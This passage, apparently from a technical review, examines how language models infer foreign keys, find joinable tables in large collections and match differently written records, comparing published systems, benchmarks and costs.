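Asking about pairs of tables reduces the number of questions, but it still gets expensive. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, using one prompt per table pair took 28,203 calls on MusicBrainz and cost about 68 yuan. The four-stage system took 2,588 calls, cost 16 yuan, and scored higher (0.96 against 0.75). But on AdventureWorks, the four-stage system cost about twice as much as using one prompt per pair.

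### From 2.46 million pairs to 354 links

Ordinary software does most of the pruning, which is the first stage. It keeps a pair of columns only if both have the same data type and every value in the first also occurs in the second. It drops columns whose types rarely identify anything, such as decimals and yes/no values. It also finds the columns, or the smallest sets of columns, that identify each row of a table. From these, the language model chooses the one most likely to be the target of a foreign key, and the software discards every pair that points anywhere else.

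The shop shows how much this achieves. Its nine columns make 81 pairs. In Orders, both order_no and amount have no repeated values, so either could technically be a key, and the model has to see that other tables would refer to an order by its number, not its price. If it chooses sensibly, four pairs remain:

- client → cust_id
- order_ref → order_no
- client → pay_id
- cust_id → pay_id

The first two are right, but the last two are coincidences. On MusicBrainz, the same procedure cut the 2.46 million pairs to 2,306. Across four models and five databases, the procedure lost one true link in total.

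In the second stage, the model reads the names of the remaining tables and writes a short summary of the database and what each table represents. Later prompts include this summary, which helps most with abbreviations. In TPC-E, the tables of daily market data and customers' holdings each have a column ending in "s_symb", for security symbol. Without the summary, the model linked the two columns because their names looked alike. With it, the model treated market data and account holdings as separate records and rejected the link. Leaving out the summary lowered F1 after the third stage by 9 to 11 points on the three larger databases and made no difference on the two small ones.

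In the third stage, the model judges each surviving pair separately. It is prompted to consider what the tables mean, how similar the names are, and whether the statistics fit. The statistics prevent some misreadings. In MusicBrainz, one column of annotation numbers appeared in scientific notation, while the column it refers to appeared as plain integers. Without the statistics, a model mistook the first column for text and rejected a true link.

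At this point the model finds almost every link, with recall of at least 0.96 on every database, but it also accepts too many wrong ones, and precision ranges from 0.56 to 0.85. F1 on TPC-H and Northwind is lower than with the single prompt. A model shown only client and pay_id may accept them as a plausible match because it isn't shown cust_id, which would be a better one.

The fourth stage deals with this by having the model review the accepted links together. If one column points to two targets, the model compares them and keeps one. If links form a loop, it removes the least plausible. In MusicBrainz, for instance, the model had linked the artist table and a table of extra artist data to each other, and had linked a third table to both. In the fourth stage, it kept artist as the main table and dropped the false links to the extra data. This stage raised precision by 14 to 36 points and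 produced the final F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00.

On TPC-H, three of the four models did worse with the four stages than with the single prompt. GPT-5 mini, for example, fell from 0.90 to 0.78, but TPC-H has only nine true links, so that is a difference of one or two mistakes. On the three larger databases, every model did better with the four stages, and GPT-5 mini scored between 0.93 and 0.95.

### How much depends on the names?

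Tang and colleagues repeated the test after removing table and column names but keeping the data types, value ranges, overlaps and sample rows. F1 fell on every database, to between 0.53 and 0.92. The drop was 8 points on Northwind and 41 on AdventureWorks.

These scores are well above what pruning alone would achieve, since accepting every surviving pair would give an F1 of at most 0.38 on any of the five databases. So the model can get some useful information from the data without names. But much of its success depends on names, especially on AdventureWorks, where there are about 2,000 candidates for 91 links.

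Some of the loss is unavoidable, because without names a person could not reliably tell whether the shop's client column refers to cust_id or pay_id either. Names are legitimate evidence, and a database expert would use them too. The practical risk is in databases whose names carry little meaning.

Removing the data but keeping the names hurt performance far less, with F1 staying between 0.91 and 1.00. However, the overlap check may have used overlaps computed from the full tables, in which case the system was not working without data. An empty column has no values that could be missing from another column, so a check on the empty tables could not have removed any pairs. Yet pruning left 2,138 pairs on MusicBrainz, fewer than before.

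Removing names also removes the chance to recognise the database. All five databases are public, and models have probably read their schemas many times. Tang and colleagues hid the databases' names in the main test but left the table and column names, which are distinctive enough to identify some of the databases. F1 could therefore have fallen because the models lost the meaning the names carried or because they could no longer recall a schema they had seen before.

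A third variation helps to separate the two. When Latin-letter abbreviations of Chinese words replaced the clear names, F1 was between 0.78 and 1.00. These abbreviations wouldn't help a model that relied only on memory of the original schema, but they keep some meaning for a model that can decipher them. F1 was higher than with no names on every database, so memory of the exact names is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

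### Model proposals and statistical proposals

Another system makes it possible to see which links came from a model and which from statistics. Nagarajan and Altman (2026), in *DBAutoDoc*, describe a tool they built to document databases that have no declared keys. They removed the keys from AdventureWorks and counted how many of its 91 links the tool recovered:

| Source of the proposal | Proposed | Correct | Precision |
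|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 76 | 15 | 20% |
| Language model | 84 | 75 | 89% |
| Both together | 160 | 90 | 56% |

The statistical part compares values and names, so it can wrongly link columns that match by coincidence, like the shop's cust_id and pay_id. The model mostly avoids these mistakes. However, the table exaggerates the model's lead because it credits each link to whichever part proposed it. When Nagarajan and Altman prevented the model from proposing links, the tool still found 49 correct ones, rather than 15. It found 90 with the model's proposals, so the fairer comparison is 90 to 49.

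They also overstate the value of the statistical filters. They report that the filters improved F1 by 23 points over the model alone, from 0.717 to 0.942. But the model made 84 proposals, and 75 of them were correct. With 91 links to find, that gives an F1 of 0.857. The 0.717 matches the combined run, which had 90 correct out of 160. So the full system beat the model's own proposals by about 8 points, and most of the 23 points came from removing false links that the statistics had introduced.

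The final score, 0.94, matches the one Tang and colleagues got on AdventureWorks with a different model and design. Both systems use simple checks on the data to rule links out and a model to judge what the columns mean. In some of the most recent comparisons between models, Nagarajan and Altman also found that Gemini models reached 0.94 and Claude models 0.93, while GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.78. They attribute 15 missed links to GPT-5.4 mini's shorter context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), but it is also a small model, and the test does not separate the two causes.

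They acknowledge that models may remember AdventureWorks from training, so they also report results on three other databases. One is a synthetic database they built themselves, with cryptic names such as "cst" and "inv_ln". The tool did very well at finding its primary keys, with an F1 of 0.976, but they had no correct answers to check the foreign keys against. The other two are private databases belonging to membership associations, where the tool proposed 193 and 490 links, but nobody had a full list of the true links for comparison. These results make it less likely that the tool depends on memory to find primary keys, but they don't settle whether it does so to find links between tables.

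### Scores on less familiar tables

*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 28,136 questions on 25 kinds of table tasks, three of which involve linking columns. In the equi-join (exact join) task, a model receives a collection of related tables and must list all the links between them. In the semantic join task, it must match values such as countries with their capitals. In the schema matching task, it receives two tables and must say which columns describe the same thing.

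GPT-5 scored 0.69 on equi-joins and 0.89 on semantic joins, and most schema-matching scores were around 0.9. Matching columns by meaning therefore seems easier than finding every link in a group of tables. Schema matching involves only two tables, while an equi-join question can exceed 100,000 tokens, or word fragments. Xing and colleagues list equi-joins among the tasks where long tables cause noticeable errors.

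In a third test of roughly the same skill, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.69 on equi-joins. That is at the bottom of its range in Tang's single-prompt test, and much closer to Tang's result than to MMQA's.

More reasoning made little difference on equi-joins. GPT-5's chat version, which answers without long deliberation, scored 0.67, and the reasoning version scored 0.69. On finding a single cell in a large table, the same versions scored 0.55 and 0.92. The answer key may partly explain the small gap on equi-joins, since a model may lose points for correct links that differ from the key's.

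The newest scores on the MMTU leaderboard date from October 2025, so they don't cover 2026 models. The leaderboard combines equi-joins and semantic joins into one score. GPT-5 scores 0.76, and two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 3 mini, share first place with 0.77. GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 0.66. Newer models clearly do better than older ones, but size no longer seems to help among the best models. On the group of tasks that includes schema matching, GPT-5 scores 0.92.

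All the high scores for foreign keys come from databases with orderly designs. *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026) reports much weaker results for a system that infers joins in loosely structured schemas, where many wrong links look plausible. On average, 40% of the links it proposed were correct (precision), and it found 17.3% of the real links (recall). The same system did far better on public benchmark databases.

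## Can models find joinable tables in a large collection?

Linking columns requires having the right tables, and in a collection of thousands, a system has to find them first. The search can start from a column, to find tables that would add to the one an analyst has, or from a question, to find every table the answer depends on. Models do well when searching from columns of names or other text, but much worse with columns of numbers. When searching from a question, they often miss needed tables that the question doesn't mention.

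### Comparing values and comparing vectors

The older way to search from a column is to compare values. If Q is the analyst's column and X is a candidate, the score is the share of Q's distinct values that also occur in X:

joinability = |Q ∩ X| / |Q|

For the shop's client column, cust_id scores 1, but so does the unrelated pay_id. Such coincidences are rarer with text. Two columns that share forty company names are probably about the same companies.

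Comparing every value is slow when there are millions of columns. LSH Ensemble, a method from 2016, instead estimates the overlap from a short fingerprint of each column. To make the fingerprint, it runs the column's values through a set of hash functions, which turn each value into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number from each function. Columns with many values in common tend to have many of the same smallest numbers. The fingerprints directly estimate a different ratio, the shared values divided by all the values in either column. LSH Ensemble has to convert this ratio into the overlap, and the conversion lets in false matches, as Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2022) explain in *DeepJoin*.

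DeepJoin first writes each column out as text. A column of company names, for example, becomes a short passage that gives the table's title, the column's name, the number of values, their longest, shortest and average lengths, and the values themselves. A language model then turns the text into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers), and a search program looks for the nearest vectors. Because the text includes the table's title and the column's name, the vector can reflect the meaning of the values as well as the values themselves.

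An ordinary language model doesn't place joinable columns close together, so Dong and colleagues trained one, DeepJoin, to do so. They gave it pairs in which at least 70% of one column's values occurred in the other, and treated columns from different pairs as unrelated. They also shuffled the values in some columns to teach it that order doesn't matter. After training on 30,000 columns, DeepJoin searched a million others, and on average 72% of its top results matched those of an exact value comparison. They designed it for text columns, so its later results on numbers are surprising.

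### A test with altered copies

TABJOINBENCH, the October 2026 test set by De and colleagues, compares these methods on tables from three sources:

- **Wikipedia tables.** Candidate pairs of columns had to link to at least five of the same people, places or other entities. One author checked 983 pairs by hand and kept 543.
- **MMQA's tables.** The correct pairs are the join conditions in MMQA's reference queries, and most of the columns contain numeric identifiers.
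- **New York City's open data.** GPT-4o split each dataset into two tables with one column in common, and the author kept 70 of the 82 splits checked.

De and colleagues then added many altered copies of the matching tables. Structural changes reorder or split a table, or drop columns that the join doesn't need. Representation changes alter how values are written, for example by changing capitalisation or renumbering identifiers. Semantic changes remove clues to meaning by replacing column names with synonyms or anonymous labels, or by abbreviating organisations' names.

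With the copies, each search has between 32 and 40 correct answers on average. Precision at R allows for this variation by setting R to the number of correct answers for each search. If a column has 32 matches, the score is the share of the first 32 results that are correct. A perfect search always scores 1, which isn't true of precision at a fixed k.

| Method | Wikipedia, P@1 | Wikipedia, P@R | Identifiers, P@1 | Identifiers, P@R | New York, P@1 | New York, P@R |
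|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSH Ensemble | 0.969 | 0.529 | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.943 | 0.592 |
| DeepJoin | 0.879 | 0.762 | 0.585 | 0.478 | 0.952 | 0.546 |
| Gemma embeddings | 0.869 | 0.749 | 0.498 | 0.344 | 0.800 | 0.617 |
| Qwen embeddings | 0.876 | 0.688 | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.900 | 0.644 |

The Gemma and Qwen models are general-purpose embedding models, which turn text into vectors but have no special training on joins.

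On Wikipedia tables, LSH Ensemble's first result is nearly always right, but DeepJoin finds more of the matches. Among the first 30 results, LSH Ensemble had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.52, while DeepJoin had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.73. LSH Ensemble returns only columns whose estimated overlap passes a threshold, so it probably often returned fewer than 30. LSH Ensemble is a good choice for an analyst who wants one safe match, but a poor one for finding all the matches.

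Value overlap fails on identifiers because many unrelated columns contain the same small numbers, as in the shop example. DeepJoin does much better, probably because it also uses names, but its first result is still wrong about four times in ten.

DeepJoin's narrow lead in the first result on the New York data is not reliable. There were 70 searches, but DeepJoin's score of 0.952 must come from a different number, because 66 successes out of 70 would give 0.943 and 67 would give 0.957.

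### When the names change

The altered copies show how much each method depends on names. These are the precision-at-R scores on the identifier tables, by type of change:

| Method | Structural | Representation | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSH Ensemble | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.155 |
| DeepJoin | 0.568 | 0.497 | 0.410 |
| Gemma embeddings | 0.450 | 0.401 | 0.219 |
| Qwen embeddings | 0.399 | 0.362 | 0.159 |

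The Gemma model scored about half as high under semantic changes as under structural ones. Semantic changes barely affect LSH Ensemble, which doesn't use the names and whose score was already low. On Wikipedia tables, however, the Gemma model scored 0.815 under structural changes and 0.788 under semantic ones, because a list of football clubs is recognisable whatever its heading. So names matter most when the values are just numbers, which fits the drop Tang and colleagues saw when they removed names from whole databases.

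Some of the scores on identifiers are probably too low. The labels cover only joins that appear in MMQA's queries, so a valid join that no query uses counts as an error. If the shop's questions never involved payments, a search from order_no that returned order_ref would be marked wrong. Renumbering can instead make a join that no longer works count as correct, because De and colleagues alter only the candidate tables. If they renumber Ana from 1 to 501 in a copy of Customers, the copy still counts as a correct match for client, although joining the two on equal values would no longer find Ana's orders.

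Each collection also has about as many tables as correct matches, so it seems to contain little except the matching tables and their copies. A real data lake would have far more tables that match nothing.

None of these scores is for a conversational model such as GPT or Claude. The Qwen model has about 0.6 billion parameters and the Gemma model about 0.3 billion, and neither can reason about a candidate table before ranking it. Conversational models usually choose among a few tables that a search has already found.

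### Tables that the question doesn't mention

A search that starts from a question also usually turns the question and each table into vectors and returns the nearest tables. Standard search methods compare the question with each table in isolation, as *REaR* (2025) points out, so a table's links to other tables can't raise its rank.

Bridge tables are hard to find by searching for tables that resemble the question, because they connect two other tables but contain nothing the question asks about. *Is Table Retrieval a Solved Problem?* (Chen, Zhang and Roth, 2024) gives the example of a bank that wants to find female account holders with both credit cards and loans. One table has the clients and their cards, and another has the loans for each account. Only a table called Disp records which client holds which account, and no word in the question resembles "Disp". A search might instead return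 tables called Card, Client and Loan, which all seem relevant but can't answer the question together if nothing links the cards to the clients.

The route between tables depends on how the database designer stored the facts, so rewording the question doesn't help. *Guided Table Retrieval for Structured Data Search* (Jindal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which Indian suppliers are shipping the most to China?" In the TPC-H database, the query must go through the Orders table to connect the shipped items to the customers, although it needs no other information from Orders. It must also use the Nation table twice, once for the supplier's country and once for the customer's.

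Chen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by choosing a set of tables that fit both the question and each other. On BIRD, this raised F1 for the first two tables from 61.3 to 72.0. But most of the gain came from splitting the question into parts and matching each part to columns, which raised F1 to 70.7 without any information about joins. Links between tables helped more on questions that needed three or more tables.

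### Following the links

*JOINGR* (De, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the work on TABJOINBENCH, uses the foreign keys that link tables as part of the search. The program starts with the five tables most similar to the question and follows links from each one for up to five steps. At each step, a small neural network divides the current table's score among its links, based on the question and what each link means. These amounts shrink with distance from the starting table. A table's final score is the sum of the amounts assigned to all the links that touch it.

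For a question about payments from Lisbon, the search would start from Customers and Payments. Both links between the shop's tables involve Orders, so Orders ends up with a score equal to those of Customers and Payments combined, even though it doesn't appear in the question.

The method helped most on BEAVER, a set of questions about real organisations' databases with cryptic table names. The part used here has 121 questions and 97 tables. With the same embedding model, average recall in the first 15 tables rose from 0.697 to 0.875, and the share of questions with every necessary table in those 15 rose from 0.339 to 0.645. With fixed weights instead of the trained network, that share was only 0.405, so the program needs both the links and a way to judge which ones to follow. With a network trained only on BIRD, it was 0.529, which suggests that some of this judgement carries over to new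 databases.

However, 15 tables is about 15% of that database. Within the first five tables, JoinGR found every table needed for only 15.7% of questions, compared with 12.4% for plain search and 17.4% for REaR. Some questions need up to seven tables, so no method could get all of them right with five. On BIRD and Spider, where most questions need only one or two tables, JoinGR improved results little or not at all within the first 15.

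JoinGR's failures on BEAVER were mostly of two kinds. In some cases, the network split the score between two plausible tables partway along a chain of links. For example, "Which department occupies the most square footage?" requires four links, and the split often happened at the third. In other cases, words such as "building" and "room" matched so many tables that the search started in the wrong places. JoinGR also needs to know the foreign keys, and if another program has to infer them, its mistakes create false paths.

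*PEARL* (Ho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this work before anyone asks a question. It looks for likely join paths and uses a language model to write a sample question for each. The search index can then store the tables on a path together, so that a search returns a bridge table along with its neighbours. On Spider questions that need three tables, recall in the first two results was 82%, compared with 63% for the next best method. But two results with one table each can cover at most 67% of the three tables needed, so part of the gain comes from counting a stored path with several tables as one result.

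### Working without declared keys

*CORE-T* (Soliman, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is for collections in which nobody has declared the keys or recorded which database each table came from. A language model first describes the purpose of each table, and ordinary software then looks for possible links. The software considers two columns only if they pass checks for inclusion and uniqueness like those that Tang and colleagues use. It scores each pair by averaging the overlap in their values (shared values divided by all values in either column) and the similarity of their names.

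In the shop, the overlap is 2/3 for client and cust_id and 3/4 for cust_id and pay_id, although only the first pair belongs together. Overlap therefore ranks the wrong pair higher, and only the column names can correct the error. On BIRD, the software chose the right columns for 84.5% of the table pairs that join, and on Spider for 69.0%.

When a question arrives, a vector search finds ten tables. A language model reads them, along with the possible links, and selects a connected group. Because it sometimes discards too much, a final step adds back tables with strong links to the group. The table shows the average results with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024:

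| Stage | BIRD, tables returned | BIRD, all necessary tables found | BIRD, table F1 | BEAVER, tables returned | BEAVER, all necessary tables found | BEAVER, table F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 10 | 94.3% | 0.310 | 10 | 25.8% | 0.333 |
| Model's selection | 2.4 | 79.0% | 0.800 | 4.6 | 15.3% | 0.436 |
| Tables added back | 3.1 | 87.0% | 0.723 | 5.3 | 17.7% | 0.430 |

Soliman and colleagues also counted how often bridge tables, which they define as necessary tables with low similarity to the question, were dropped and restored. On BIRD, the model dropped at least one in 90 of the 406 questions where it could have, and the final step restored all the missing ones in 43 of those 90. For one question about school funding in Riverside, the final step restored the table that held the answer. For another, about playing cards, it added a useless table when the model had already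 found both necessary ones.

On BEAVER, the main problem was that the first ten tables lacked at least one needed table for about three-quarters of the questions, and all the later steps choose from those ten. A stronger model might drop fewer bridge tables, but it could not fix this. JoinGR can reach tables outside its starting set, but it had declared keys and a smaller collection to search. CORE-T had no declared keys and a larger collection, and 214 of the 463 tables it searched were empty, so they had no values to compare.

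Missing tables make the query that follows less likely to be correct. On MMQA's multi-table questions, GPT-4o mini wrote a correct query 35.8% of the time when CORE-T chose the tables using Llama 3.1 8B, and 65.8% when given exactly the right tables. On BEAVER, the right tables raised its accuracy only from 5.3% to 6.8%. Some of that is due to the test itself, since a fifth of the reference queries return nothing, but finding the tables was clearly not the only obstacle.

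## Can models match records whose identifiers are written differently?

A query can use the right tables and the right columns and still return nothing, because two tables often write the same name differently. Guan, Ge and He (2026), in *UBER-JOIN*, give examples from two lists of hospitals:

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| 102 Pok Fu Lam Road, Hong Kong / Queen Mary Hospital | Queen Mary Hospital (Hong Kong) |
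| CHOP | Children's Hospital of Philadelphia |
| Hospital for Special Surgery | HSS |
| Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg | Heidelberg University Hospital |

A person can match all four rows, but an equality condition matches none of them because it requires every character to be the same. The database reports no error, so the two lists appear to have no hospitals in common.

### Rewriting values or judging pairs

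One strategy is to have a model make the values identical. For the first row, given a few samples, it can write a short program that moves the hospital's name to the front and puts the city in brackets. No rule turns CHOP into Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, but the model can write a lookup table from what it learned about hospitals in training. Either way, the database then matches the values, so the number of model calls doesn't increase as the tables grow.

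A correct program may still leave a stray comma or a different word order. The system in *MetaJoin* (2025) therefore keeps a pair of values that still differ after rewriting if each is the other's closest match and the two are similar enough.

The other strategy is to show the model two rows and ask whether they refer to the same thing. This can handle any mixture of differences, but the cost grows with the number of pairs. Trummer (2025), in *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently*, gives the cost of asking about every pair:

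cost = r₁ × r₂ × (p + s₁ + s₂ + g)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of rows, p is the length of the instructions in tokens, s₁ and s₂ are the average row lengths in tokens, and g is the cost of the one-word answer relative to reading a token. Two tables of 10,000 rows make 100 million pairs. At 100 tokens a row, the rows alone add up to 20 billion tokens, which cost $600,000 at the GPT-4 price Trummer used. Models are cheaper now, but two tables of 250,000 rows make 62.5 billion pairs, 625 times as many.

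As with pairs of columns, false matches also add up. Even one wrong acceptance per million pairs would produce about 62,500 of them here.

### Ways to avoid most of the comparisons

LOTUS, the system introduced in *Semantic Operators* (2024), turns the values into vectors and measures how close each pair is, which takes much less computation than a model call. The model labels a sample of pairs, and LOTUS uses the labels to set two cut-offs. It accepts pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends only the rest to the model. When matching values don't resemble each other, as with a paper's abstract and the name of the dataset it uses, the model can first predict the matching value for each row. LOTUS then compares the prediction's vector with the vectors of the values in the other table.

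Vectors help less when records are long. In *Featurized-Decomposition Join*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) tried to match police documents about the same incident. BARGAIN, a refinement of the LOTUS approach, still sent about 80% of the pairs to the model. Their method, FDJ, has the model extract details such as the date, the place and the officers' names once from each document. Ordinary software compares these details, and the model checks only the pairs whose details agree closely enough. On six datasets, FDJ cost about half as much as BARGAIN on average.

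Another way to reduce the number of calls is to put many rows in one prompt. Trummer's Adaptive-Join shows the model a block of rows from each table and asks for all the matches between them. If the answer is cut off because the list of matches is too long, the program tries again with smaller blocks. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) has a model choose the block sizes after seeing three rows from each table. In its example, five calls replace 225.

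*Cortex AISQL* (2025) describes how the data company Snowflake turns some joins into multiple-choice questions. The system shows the model one row and the values in the other table, then asks which values fit. For two 500-row tables based on CNN news articles, this cut the number of model calls from 250,000 to 1,000 and the running time from 4.4 hours to 3.8 minutes, while F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.89.

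Showing a model the alternatives can also prevent false matches. On a company-matching test called NASDAQ, judging each pair separately gave a precision of 0.029, or more than 30 wrong matches for every right one. Choosing from the list raised precision to 0.851. Tang and colleagues similarly found that reviewing competing links between columns together removed many false ones. But the model may choose too few matches. On EURLEX, a test of assigning documents to categories, choosing from the list lowered recall from 0.83 to 0.21.

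### How Uber-Join decides what to try

Uber-Join, the system Guan and colleagues built, combines the two strategies. The user sets a budget and a precision target, and the system tries to find as many matches as it can while meeting both. It can use fuzzy joins, transformation joins (a program rewrites the values), semantic joins (which here rely on a lookup table), and direct joins (a model judges the rows). It can also chain them, so that a program rearranges a name, for example, before a fuzzy join handles a remaining typo.

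At each step, Uber-Join either creates a new join or checks an existing one, whichever it estimates will yield the most new correct matches per dollar. It scores an untried method as if it could match every remaining row, so each method it can afford is likely to be tried at least once. After that, it caps the estimate at the better of the method's last two results. This cap is reasonable because repeating a method usually adds little. Over 141 datasets, the first fuzzy join that a model set up found 40.6% of the matches on average, and a second one added 1.9%. The drop was smaller for lookup tables, from 36.9% to 9.2%.

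Most of the joins are programs that run on whole tables without any model calls. The model then checks a random sample of the pairs each program proposes. From that sample, Uber-Join calculates a cautious minimum for the number of correct pairs, which is the smallest number that would not make such a good sample too unlikely. It accepts the new pairs only if

(sum of the minimum numbers of correct pairs) / (number of pairs accepted) ≥ precision target

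where both totals include the new pairs.

Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a list of 257 hospitals, a budget of $1 and a target of 0.90. The first fuzzy join proposes 100 pairs. The model checks 40 and approves all of them, which puts the minimum at 93 correct pairs, so Uber-Join accepts all 100. A looser fuzzy join proposes 80 more, but only 12 of the 40 sampled pairs are correct, so Uber-Join rejects the join and keeps only those 12.

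Later, a lookup table produces 55 candidate pairs, and 36 of the 40 in the sample pass. After Uber-Join drops the four wrong ones, the minimum is 44 correct out of 51, or 0.86, below the target. But the minimum for the whole result would still be 0.93, so Uber-Join accepts the 51 pairs. It spends its last 16 cents having a model match 20 of the remaining rows directly. The final result has 236 pairs, 232 of them correct, for a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.90.

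In the experiments, each sample has up to 100 pairs, and Uber-Join can draw two more samples if the first does not meet the target. The method guarantees the target with 90% confidence, provided that the model's judgements are correct. Between 96% and 99% of the pairs the model approved were correct. On the two benchmarks where Guan and colleagues varied the target, every result met targets of up to 0.90. With a target of 0.98, 27 of the 50 datasets in one benchmark fell short because the model's judgements were not that accurate.

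### Results against 16 other methods

Guan and colleagues used three existing benchmarks and built a fourth, JOIN-HARD:

- **AFJ** has 50 datasets of names from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The names changed between 2013 and later versions through small edits, added explanations or renaming.
- **AJ** has 31 pairs of web tables that write the same things in different formats, such as "John Smith" and "Smith, J."
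- **SJ** has 50 pairs of columns with related meanings, such as US states and their capitals.
- **JOIN-HARD** has ten datasets whose first table has 250,000 rows. In five of them, the second table is just as long.

The 16 baselines include LOTUS, FDJ, Adaptive-Join, Snowflake's AISQL and three coding agents, which write and run their own matching script. The score is recall, but a result with precision below 0.90 counts as zero. Each method that calls a model had $1 per dataset. These are some of the scores:

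| Method | Model | JOIN-HARD | AFJ | AJ | SJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber-Join | GPT-5.4 | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.996 | 0.937 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 0.771 | 0.681 | 0.992 | 0.956 |
| Uber-Join | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.949 | 0.753 | 0.996 | 0.951 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.695 | 0.568 | 0.992 | 0.959 |
| Choice from the 10 nearest rows | GPT-5.4 | 0.003 | 0.707 | 0.936 | 0.686 |
| AISQL | GPT-5.4 | 0.000 | 0.249 | 0.840 | 0.935 |
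| LOTUS | GPT-5.4 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.678 | 0.261 |
| Adaptive-Join | GPT-5.4 | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.616 | 0.437 |
| FDJ | GPT-5.4 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.461 | 0.343 |

Scores on JOIN-HARD are near zero mostly because $1 covers so little of the work when a model has to read the rows. With no spending limit, choosing from the ten nearest rows would reach about 0.77 for an estimated $588 per dataset. AISQL would also reach 0.77, at an estimated cost of about $1 million, though estimates go as low as $301 depending on how many comparisons the system is assumed to avoid. Uber-Join reached 0.94 for $4.44.

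The coding agents are a fairer comparison, because they also write programs and spent less than a dollar even without a limit. Codex scored between 0.66 and 0.78 on JOIN-HARD in seven runs with different budgets, and Uber-Join never scored below 0.86. But JOIN-HARD has only ten datasets, and one result just under the precision threshold can lower the average by up to 0.1, so a few such results could account for much of the gap. On AJ and SJ, the best agents did about as well as Uber-Join.

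JOIN-HARD also suits methods that write programs. Many of its mismatches come from fixed rules, such as rearranging words or swapping two neighbouring letters, which a program can often undo. It is a good test of scale and of combining methods, since even the best single program, chosen using the correct answers, scored only 0.51. It provides less evidence about how methods handle large tables whose names differ in irregular ways.

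### Matching values while looking for a join path

Uber-Join is given the two tables to match, whereas *EcoTable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions and a collection of loosely organised files, so it must also find the tables and the links between them. A small model first estimates how likely each pair of tables is to join. EcoTable then finds the most promising path through the tables a question needs, including bridge tables, and a large language model checks only the links on that path. If the large model rejects a link, EcoTable looks for another path.

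In the join-validation task, the model receives about 50 rows from each table and picks out columns that might match. It then receives all the distinct values in those columns and decides whether the columns can be joined. In the transformation task, the model writes code to make the values equal, for example by standardising dates or splitting "Regular (Version 1)" into a service type and a version. After each step, the system measures what share of one column's values now occurs in the other, and the model decides whether to continue.

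EcoTable's F1 for join paths was 0.79 on a collection of 69 advertising tables and 0.65 on 1,214 tables based on New York City's open data. A version that used the large model for every step scored 0.52 on the New York collection, mainly because it selected too many irrelevant tables. None of these scores isolates the matching of differently written values. The New York scores cover both 248 exact joins and 204 fuzzy ones.

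Wang and colleagues also reviewed 100 errors by hand. They don't say whether that is the total or the number for each model and task. The table gives the percentage of errors of each type:

| Task | Type of error | GPT-4o | Qwen3 Max | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join validation | Misread meaning | 68 | 53 | 45 |
| Join validation | Missing domain knowledge | 32 | 47 | 55 |
| Transformation | Misread meaning | 55 | 70 | 67 |
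| Transformation | Missing domain knowledge | 32 | 21 | 25 |
| Transformation | Faulty code | 13 | 9 | 8 |

They say misread meanings are the most common type of error, which is true in every case except DeepSeek's join validation. One reason they give is that joins need exact logical matches, while models rely on language patterns that "favor broad similarity over strict logic".

Some of their examples fit this explanation. One model joined a factory's internal part numbers to a supplier's because the column names and some of the values looked alike, although the two numbering systems were unrelated. Another model replaced "Google Cloud LLC" with the name of its parent company, "Alphabet Inc", in data where the two had to stay separate.

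But the error counts don't test the explanation, because they show only the share of mistakes of each type, not whether models make more mistakes when unrelated values look alike. The part-number mistake could also have happened because nothing in the tables indicated where the numbers came from. A person with the same two columns might have made it too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how similar the values look while giving the model everything it needs to tell them apart.

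### Lookalikes and other hard cases

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Its dataset contains 755,540 pairs of records, mostly of people and organisations, from sources such as sanctions lists. An automatic search had already removed pairs with nothing in common, so the remaining non-matches often look like matches. In one pair, two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have different national ID numbers and different fathers. An older rule-based program still gave them a match score of 0.98.

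Overall, that program had an F1 of 0.913 and a precision of only 0.84, because it accepted too many lookalikes. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.990, and a much smaller open model had a precision of 0.986. So models can often reject a lookalike when the records contain the evidence to do so. The scores are somewhat inflated, because a third of the pairs are matches that follow automatically from other matches. A program that always answered "match" would also score 0.870.

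Models now handle changes of format in identifiers very well, as the AJ scores show, and they also do well with widely known facts such as state capitals. They do less well when names have changed in irregular ways. On AFJ, the best score for any method and model was 0.795, and choosing from the ten nearest names never scored above 0.723. Smith and colleagues found that models also had trouble matching transliterated names. In about 4% of the study's pairs, one name is in the Latin alphabet and the other is in a different script.

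Matching codes can require knowledge that a model lacks. In one of EcoTable's failures, the model did not know that the first digit of a New York property code stands for the borough, so it could not match a 1 to Manhattan. Keys can also contain errors. The Data Agent Benchmark, which tests agents that query several databases, includes deliberately corrupted keys.

Product listings are difficult to match because a tiny difference can matter more than a large one. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis, 2026) gives the example of "Sony PS5 Base Console, 1TB Storage" and "PlayStation 5 Standard Edition 1000GB". These are the same product, but the listings share no words, so a word search misses the match. A vector search finds it but also returns the PlayStation 4 version, whose listing differs by one digit. In the paper's tests, combining the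 two searches found the most true matches, or nearly the most. A further step still has to reject the PlayStation 4. Using a large model for that step can improve accuracy but costs much more than using a smaller, specialised one.

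## How often do joins fail when a model writes a whole query?

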